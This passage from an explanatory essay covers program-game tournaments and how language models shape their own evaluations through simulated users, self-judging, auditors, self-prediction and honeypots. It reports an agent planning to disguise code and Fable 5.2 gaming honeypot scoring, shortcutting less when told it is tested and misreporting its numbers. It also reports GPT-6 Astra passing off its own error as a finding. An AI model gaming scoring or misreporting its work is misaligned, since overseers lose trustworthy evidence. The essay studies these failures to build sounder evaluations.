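A follow-up in 2014 used the repeated game, with matches of 100 rounds, and gave programs a built-in way to run each other. Eight of the eleven entries used simulation in at least some situations. Mutual simulation could end because a program could simulate later rounds of the same match, and the match had a last round. The number of rounds left works like the decreasing counter in the second section.

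A program could deter defection in the known last round by simulating its opponent on that round in advance and starting to defect early if the simulated opponent defected. The organiser ran the whole elimination tournament 1,000 times. In 963 of the runs, the same three programs tied for first place, cooperating with one another throughout the final. All three simulated their opponents and generally cooperated with those that would punish a defection.

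Time limits still mattered, and one of the three ran its own simulations for only a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it would not run out of time.

### Winning with 240 characters

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a tournament for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and every program also played itself. The penalty for not halting was much harsher than Mennen's. A program that took more than one second to answer, even once, was disqualified, and the tournament restarted without it.

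Of 62 submissions, 42 lasted to the end. The organiser removed eight before the start, mostly for changing variables outside their own code, and twelve during play. Eight of those twelve had syntax errors, and the last one removed had tried to simulate another entry.

| Program | Points |
|---|---|
| Winner, which simulated its opponents | 85.5 |
| Second place, with hard-coded responses | 80.0 |
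| Third place, also hard-coded | 76.7 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 |
| Always defect | 57.0 |
| Always cooperate | 42.3 |

If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84, and only the winner scored more. On each turn, the winner simulated its opponent three times to see what the opponent would do now, after one defection, and after two in a row. If the results were "cooperate, defect, defect", the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, and cooperated with programs that would punish a defection.

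The winner's code also has a way to avoid the regress. When it ran an opponent, it presented the text of tit for tat as its own source code. An opponent that ran the code it was shown would run one short line that halts at once. Filan's objection to testing an opponent against a different program has less force here, because the winner did play tit for tat against every opponent that passed.

Some entries tried to detect simulation by checking the name of the function that had called them. The winner got around this by rebuilding the organiser's wrapper inside its 240 characters, instead of using the function that the rules provided for running code. In another contest with readable code, described in *The Darwin Game*, one entry simulated only opponents with at most two opening brackets in their code, because a longer program might be slow or contain a trap for simulators. The rules for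 a second tournament on Manifold give each program a ready-made function for simulation.

Filan, who came third, recalls that many entrants also used simple text searches, looking for a string that by itself would mean "I will cooperate". He thinks such searches are better than nothing when a program has little time to compute.

### Playing to win the tournament

In a program game, players care only about their own payoffs. A tournament with a prize for first place also rewards lowering other people's scores, a problem that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses. For example, the nine-second wait in Mennen's tournament gained its author nothing directly but could reduce a simulator's payoff from 1 to 0. In the 2014 tournament, one program defected near the end of a match, which lost it 2 points and its rival 5. That is a mistake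 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can help a program win an elimination contest.

On Manifold, each person could enter three programs and bet on the result. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to enter two programs that cooperated only with the third. The winning program benefited from four others that favoured it. Another entrant had submitted three of those, hoping to profit by betting on the winning program. The person who entered the winning program had not arranged this, and by their own analysis, the top five would have finished in the same order without such help.

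These contests are therefore weak evidence about program equilibrium, and they rank programs only against whatever else people happened to submit. The proofs mostly leave out bugs, time limits and opponents that behave at random, but the contests show that these can decide the result.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read strategies written as programs. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from an existing library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In the masked version of the programs, they removed comments and class names. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions and variables with meaningless strings.

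| Model | Plain | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise famous strategies by name. Mistral Small's immediate answers were less accurate than always giving the more common answer, which scores at least 50 per cent on a yes-or-no test. All the models did worse on programs that randomise, which make up 85 of the 239.

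These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The test is also much easier than a program game, because the opponent is fixed and trivial, and a model never has to predict a program that is trying to predict it.

### Programs that stop reading each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

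The agents had one of three goals: maximise the score, maximise it while cooperating wherever possible, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds. In every round, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which received the opponent's current code while it played.

All three types scored highest against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round, and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before. The language model read the opponent's last program between rounds, so the new program had less need to read code during play. In the prisoner's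 dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulates its opponent. For each of its own moves, the program works out the opponent's reply, then picks the move with the best result. The agent planned to hide this behind harmless-looking function names. The program simulates the opponent using a copy of the simple rule the opponent used in the previous round, not the opponent's current code. That rule doesn't simulate anyone, so no regress can arise. The published code also seems to pass the two coins to this rule in the wrong order, so the simulated opponent tends to chase the wrong colour.

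The experiments therefore provide little evidence about mutual simulation. The prompts in the appendix allow programs to parse each other's text and use a few standard modules, but include no rule for two programs that run each other.

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two agents wrote their programs without consulting each other, then played 20 rounds. Over ten such matches, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected throughout unless their texts matched. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when in doubt, and following those suggestions could produce the same numbers without judging similarity.

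Other researchers also have a language model read the programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hold one player's program fixed while a model rewrites the other's in response, using scores and software tests as feedback. The players take turns being rewritten, which avoids the regress. They report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where neither player is tempted to cheat. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses a language model to write best responses, in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but its programs see only the state of the game.

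### Which programs spread?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. They call the results approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the analysis compares only three sets of instructions and doesn't check whether some other program could do better.

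Duclaux and colleagues applied the same method to eight short programs, including a FairBot with a limit on proof length, CUPOD and the two constant strategies. Two of the match outcomes depend on an open question about proof length. All the simulated populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot survived alone in some populations, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a version of tit for tat.

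This is much more cooperation than Mennen's tournament produced, even though some programs in their wider collection come from it. One reason may be that the eight programs contain no bugs or random choices and never run out of time. A population also has many generations to eliminate exploiters, while Mennen's entrants had one attempt.

Duclaux and colleagues then limited how much information each program had about its opponent. More information led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs had very little. The researchers see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are meant to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

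### Strategies in plain English

Glass does away with programs altogether. Each player submits a short document in English, and a language model reads two documents and decides how one player treats the other. That player either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. The players then swap roles, and the points, which rise with the logarithm of the amount, form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
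|---|---|---|
| Share | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Take | 7.55 | 4.11 |

Nine strategies played each other and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The strategy of always taking came last with 40.4 points, and always sharing came second to last with 48.1. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

Glass also simulated selection among the nine strategies. When selection was strong, unconditional sharers died out in about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting mixtures. In the rest, they survived because another strategy protected them by taking from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. The outcome thus depended on whether exploiting an unconditional cooperator was acceptable, the question on which Filan and Oesterheld disagreed.

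The top strategy, with 59.1 points, follows the same rule as `mirror`, sharing exactly when the other player would share with it. When two copies of the document meet, the judge picks sharing, although taking would be just as consistent. Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than to the strategy. If the judge had picked taking in that one match, the strategy would have dropped from first place to joint third.

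## What goes wrong when a language model's outputs shape its own evaluation?

Ordinary evaluations also let language models influence the results, as the judge did in Glass's game, and sometimes the model with that influence is the one being tested. A test harness is the software that sets a test's tasks, runs the model on them and scores the result. The tested model can enter its own harness in several roles:

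| Role | What the model supplies |
|---|---|
| Simulated user | The messages the agent has to answer |
| Judge | The score, or a choice between two answers |
| Opponent | The other side's moves |
| Test author or auditor | The questions, or the attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Predictor | A forecast of its own answers |

These tests nearly always halt. The usual problem is that the score mixes the model's skill at the task with its behaviour in shaping the evaluation.

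### Two models in one score

Let *F*(*a*, *b*) be the average score of model *a* when model *b* fills the other role. A test with a fixed partner reports *F*(*m*, *b*) for each model *m*. If every model is its own partner, the test reports *F*(*m*, *m*). The numbers below are invented, for two models that work as customer-service agents:

| Invented scores | A plays the customer | B plays the customer | C plays the customer |
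|---|---|---|---|
| A is the agent | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| B is the agent | 52 | 68 | 64 |

A is the better agent with every customer. But if each model plays its own customer, A scores 60 and B scores 68. The gap splits into two parts:

*F*(B, B) − *F*(A, A) = [*F*(B, B) − *F*(A, B)] + [*F*(A, B) − *F*(A, A)] = −7 + 15 = 8.

The first bracket compares the agents and the second compares the customers. B wins because it is an easy customer. A developer who keeps the model version with the highest *F*(*m*, *m*) will therefore select for easy customers as well as good agents.

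In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every model breaks even on average against a copy of itself, so the score *F*(*m*, *m*) does not measure skill.

The remedy is to test every model against the same frozen partners, whose weights, prompts and settings never change. Comparing the models' results with one partner means reading down one column of the table. That partner might suit one model better than another, so it is safer to use several and report each column. If the columns rank the models differently, there is no single ranking to report.

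### How much does the simulated user matter?

Quite a lot goes wrong, on current evidence. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the user, across 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks. A separate score measures how often the simulated user followed all its instructions, such as not volunteering information before the agent asks for it.

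| Simulated user | Agent's average reward | User followed all instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 15.2 points with the same agent. Each user attempted each task only once, which gives every average a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could explain the order of the top three but not the full range. GPT-5.5 did worst with a user from its own company. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4o gained nothing from playing its own customer, though Jain and Sandhu did not try GPT-5.5 as the user.

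The agent's reward is also a poor measure of whether the simulated user followed its instructions. In 24.4 per cent of successful conversations, the user broke at least one. The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opens by stating a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls, so it received full marks for a shorter task. Jain and Sandhu point out that this also matters for training, since developers now use simulated users in reinforcement learning, and an agent trained with such a user would be rewarded for skipping the questions.

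A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries play the customer for GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs as both agent and customer. With participants from the United States, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three. Some of the first gap is probably luck, because GPT-4o could fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes complete. But it did worse with people on the second group of tasks, so simulated customers were not consistently easier or harder than people.

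The errors also differed between groups. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customer predicted its results less accurately for the second group. Keeping the simulated customer fixed makes comparisons between models fair, but it doesn't correct these errors. To address them, researchers have to replace the simulated customer with people while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also uses this design.

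### Do judges favour their own answers?

When a model acting as judge picks its own answer, it may be biased, its answer may be better, or it may be unable to tell which answer is better. Early studies that only counted how often models picked their own answers could not separate these explanations.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. A pair counted as equal if the scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty then judged its own answer against an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The researchers subtracted from each judge's rate of self-votes the rate at which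 it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral, so testers can't apply one standard adjustment to models' ratings of their own answers. Asking the judge to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by only 31.5 per cent on average.

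The method depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying which answers are equal. If a judge's standards differ from theirs, the difference can look like a bias for or against its own answers. Yang and colleagues say they left the scorers' families out of the test, but their twenty models include two Gemma models from Google, which also makes Gemini.

A different control gives a much smaller estimate of self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions that the judge had answered badly. They measured the probability it gave to choosing its own bad answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured again. Only the excess of the first probability over the second could be self-preference. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its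 own inferior answers a probability of 39.1 per cent, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models'. GPT-4, judging news summaries, was less likely to choose its own bad summary than another model's. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older models and still found that some genuine self-preference remained in some of them, especially the larger Qwen models. Both studies also found judges that mark their own answers down. Many judges seem to vote for their own bad answers because they can't recognise a bad answer, rather than out of self-preference, but that is still a good reason not to use them as judges.

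Testers can also compare a model's work with an outside standard, such as what an employer expects of its staff. Hong (2026) did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for Epoch's employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

If a language model has to be the judge, choosing a different one from the same company may not fully remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that functioned similarly to them. But *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories by the judge's own family. It also found that judges trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently, so a panel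 of such judges may disagree for reasons unrelated to who wrote each story. Testers should at least hide who wrote each text, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels alone can bias a judge for or against a text.

### Writing the test and auditing a relative

A model that writes a test can leave out whatever it fails to detect, and if it also grades the answers, the same gap appears in the grading. In *UserProxyBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 2,141 criteria for the simulated users and later graded the users. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria before the grading, and Jain and Sandhu excluded Claude Opus 4.8 from the list of users because it had helped build the test.

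Some telecom tasks require the user to take a particular action, such as changing a phone setting. The software records whether it did, so checking this needed no judge. The user missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the grader passed it on every criterion. Another grader might also have missed those 23 failures, but the tester would not have known about them without the software's record.

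In an automated audit, one model talks to another for many turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One reason to use an auditor related to the target is that it may be better at predicting what the target will do. Garg argues against this because a monitor built on the same base model may share the target's values and blind spots.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes automated behavioural tests, in some of which one instance of the model tried to get harmful behaviour out of another. In about 13 per cent of the tests, the conversation drifted within 50 turns into expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity. An audit that ends this way has stopped testing anything, but a harness that counts only harmful replies would record it as a pass.

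This does not show that an unrelated auditor would have done better. To find out, a tester would have to hold the target fixed and vary the auditor, as Jain and Sandhu did with users.

Another precaution is to check results on something the model has not been optimising. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, by repeatedly improving a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Methods developed this way could easily fit only those benchmarks, so the researchers also tested the best ones on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. The methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

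### Can a model predict its own answers?

A test of self-prediction needs two separate conversations and a rival predictor:

1. The tester asks the model a question and records some property of the answer, such as its second letter.
2. In a new conversation, the tester describes the question and asks what the second letter of the model's answer would be.
3. A second model, trained on records of the first model's behaviour, makes the same prediction.

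The test includes a rival predictor because a model may be able to predict its own answers without self-knowledge. If nearly every model would answer "Paris", any of them can predict that the second letter will be "a". Only an advantage over a well-informed outsider suggests that the model is using information about itself that the outsider can't access.

The first model should also predict without working through the question, because if it can reason at length, it can write out the whole answer and read off the second letter. This one-way simulation works for the same reason that Newcomb's predictor does. Randomness also limits the score. A model that answers "A" 70 per cent of the time and "B" otherwise can't predict a single answer with more than 70 per cent accuracy, even if it predicts those percentages perfectly.

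Binder, Chua and colleagues used this design in *Looking Inward* (2024), after training models to predict their own behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data did, and still did so after further training had changed their behaviour. The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Garg lists three later studies that found a similar advantage. In one of them, models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable.

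Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. These models were not specially trained to predict themselves, which may explain the difference.

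An evaluation can also avoid asking a model to report on itself. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* uses a "delegate game", in which a model shows its confidence through its choice of questions to hand over. The reasoning is that models learn to produce plausible text, so a plausible statement about themselves is weak evidence.

### Showing the model its prediction

All these tests keep the prediction out of the model's conversation, so the correct prediction is whatever the model answers, regardless of what the tester predicts. If the tester adds "you are going to answer A" to the question, the model is answering a different question, and a correct prediction *p* must satisfy *p* = *f*(*p*), where *f*(*p*) is the model's answer after seeing *p*.

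Two of the four rules in the second section are to copy the prediction and to do the opposite. A model following the first would get a perfect score for self-knowledge without having any, and a model following the second would get zero.

Real models would probably fall somewhere in between. Take two invented ones:

| Probability of answering A | After seeing "A" | After seeing "B" |
|---|---|---|
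| Agreeable model | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Contrary model | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the tester shows "A" with probability *x*, the contrary model answers A with probability 0.2*x* + 0.7(1 − *x*) = 0.7 − 0.5*x*. The two probabilities are equal when *x* is 7/15, or about 0.47, so there is a forecast that comes true on average, as there was for the glass box. But the individual predictions match the answers only 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. For the agreeable model, the probabilities are equal when *x* is 6/7, and the predictions match 83 per cent of the time.

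The two models might have predicted themselves equally well in separate conversations. The gap between 25 and 83 per cent comes from how they react to being told the prediction. A tester can study that reaction by showing the model both predictions, whatever it forecast, and reporting the two columns of the table.

Sometimes a model's prediction of its answer ends up in its input by accident. This happens when a tester asks for the prediction and then the answer in the same conversation. Saved notes can also put the prediction in the input.

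### A model in conversation with itself

When two copies of a model talk, both replies come from the same function. If each reply depended only on the last message, the conversation would be

*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*f*(*x*₁)), …

In reality each copy reads the whole conversation and picks its words partly at random, so *f* takes a transcript and returns a slightly longer one. The comparison is still useful because it shows how small tendencies add up through repetition. Suppose each message moves the tone a tenth of the remaining distance towards a particular mood. A reader would hardly notice this in a single reply, but after 30 messages the tone has gone 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of the way. That mood is a fixed point, and it is called an attractor because the conversation moves towards it from elsewhere.

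The Claude Opus 4 system card reports that Anthropic had two instances of the model talk to each other with little or no task. Anthropic analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and nearly all turned to consciousness or the nature of the models' own existence. Most went on to mutual thanks and talk of cosmic unity, and some ended in emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained for it.

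Such conversations may not show what the model really cares about when left alone. Given the arithmetic above, a very slight lean towards warmth or agreement could be enough to produce them, because neither participant steers the conversation elsewhere. The evidence in the system card doesn't settle this, but it does show that a model's behaviour over 30 turns with a copy of itself may look nothing like its behaviour in one reply to a person.

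Later work found attractors in more routine tasks. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The wording tended to settle into a cycle of two versions, each leading back to the other. This pattern persisted when they increased the randomness or alternated between different models. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2025) passed texts along chains of model calls in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than tightly specified ones, and toxicity converged on particular levels more strongly than length did.

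So replacing one of the two copies with another model may not be enough to stop the drift. Giving the simulated user a specific task should help, though it didn't prevent the drift in Anthropic's automated tests. Testers can also compare scores from early and late turns and check whether the conversation is still about the task.

### When the agent can reach the scoring

A model working as an agent can write files and run programs, and its score may depend on some of them. If it can change the code or data used to score it, its output affects both what is evaluated and how. The score is then no longer evidence that the model did the task. In training, the reward would also teach the model to make such changes again.

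Researchers measure this with honeypots, tests whose scoring has a deliberate weakness. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short and tentative investigation, counted how often two Claude models took a shortcut in two versions of one such test. The versions differed only in whether they opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

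| Model | Took a shortcut without the line | Took a shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's result depends heavily on the test's description of itself, which is the problem of test recognition from an earlier section. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. That is only one task, but it is the kind of case where a low honeypot score would be misleading.

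The investigation also shows why reading a model's account of its work can't replace inspecting the work. In some runs, Fable 5.2's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. peralice at first believed the description and thought the automatic grader had made a mistake.

### Rules for building the harness

The first rule is to freeze every model in the harness. A tester should record the exact version, prompt and settings of each simulated user, judge and auditor, and use the same ones for every model tested. This is difficult with hosted models because companies withdraw them. Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study, but Anthropic had retired it. A tester can store an open-weight model indefinitely, and its quality may be only slightly lower. In Jain and Sandhu's test, Gemma-31B followed its instructions almost as often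 as Gemini 3.5 Flash and cost 1.75 cents a conversation instead of 5.58. If the partner has to be a copy of the tested model, the copy needs its own memory and files, as the section on building such environments explains.

The tester should also log the random seeds, with separate ones for the agent and its partner. Giving every agent the same partner seeds makes the comparison depend less on luck. Seeds may not be enough to reproduce a run on a hosted service, so the tester should also keep the full transcripts and run each task more than once.

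If the agent can call copies of itself, the harness needs a limit on the total number of calls. A limit on depth alone is too loose, because if each copy calls two more, going ten levels below the first produces 2,047 runs in total. All the copies should share one budget, which the harness enforces from outside. As with the decreasing counter, it is better not to tell a copy how deep it is.

After the agent submits its work and stops, a separate system that the agent can't reach should score it using clean copies of the tests and data. If the scorer is a language model, it should treat the agent's text as material to assess, not as instructions, and it should examine the agent's actions as well as its text. The missed phone settings in *UserProxyBench* show why it helps to add at least one check that doesn't use a model.

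Finally, the tester has to state in advance how they will treat unfinished runs. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks and gets 54 right. Its score is 90 per cent if the tester drops the unfinished runs and 54 per cent if they count as failures. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the model or the equipment was at fault, but the tester should report how many runs didn't finish and why. Jain and Sandhu do this for the seven of their 2,625 conversations they couldn't score.

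Models that run evaluations need the same rule. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do.
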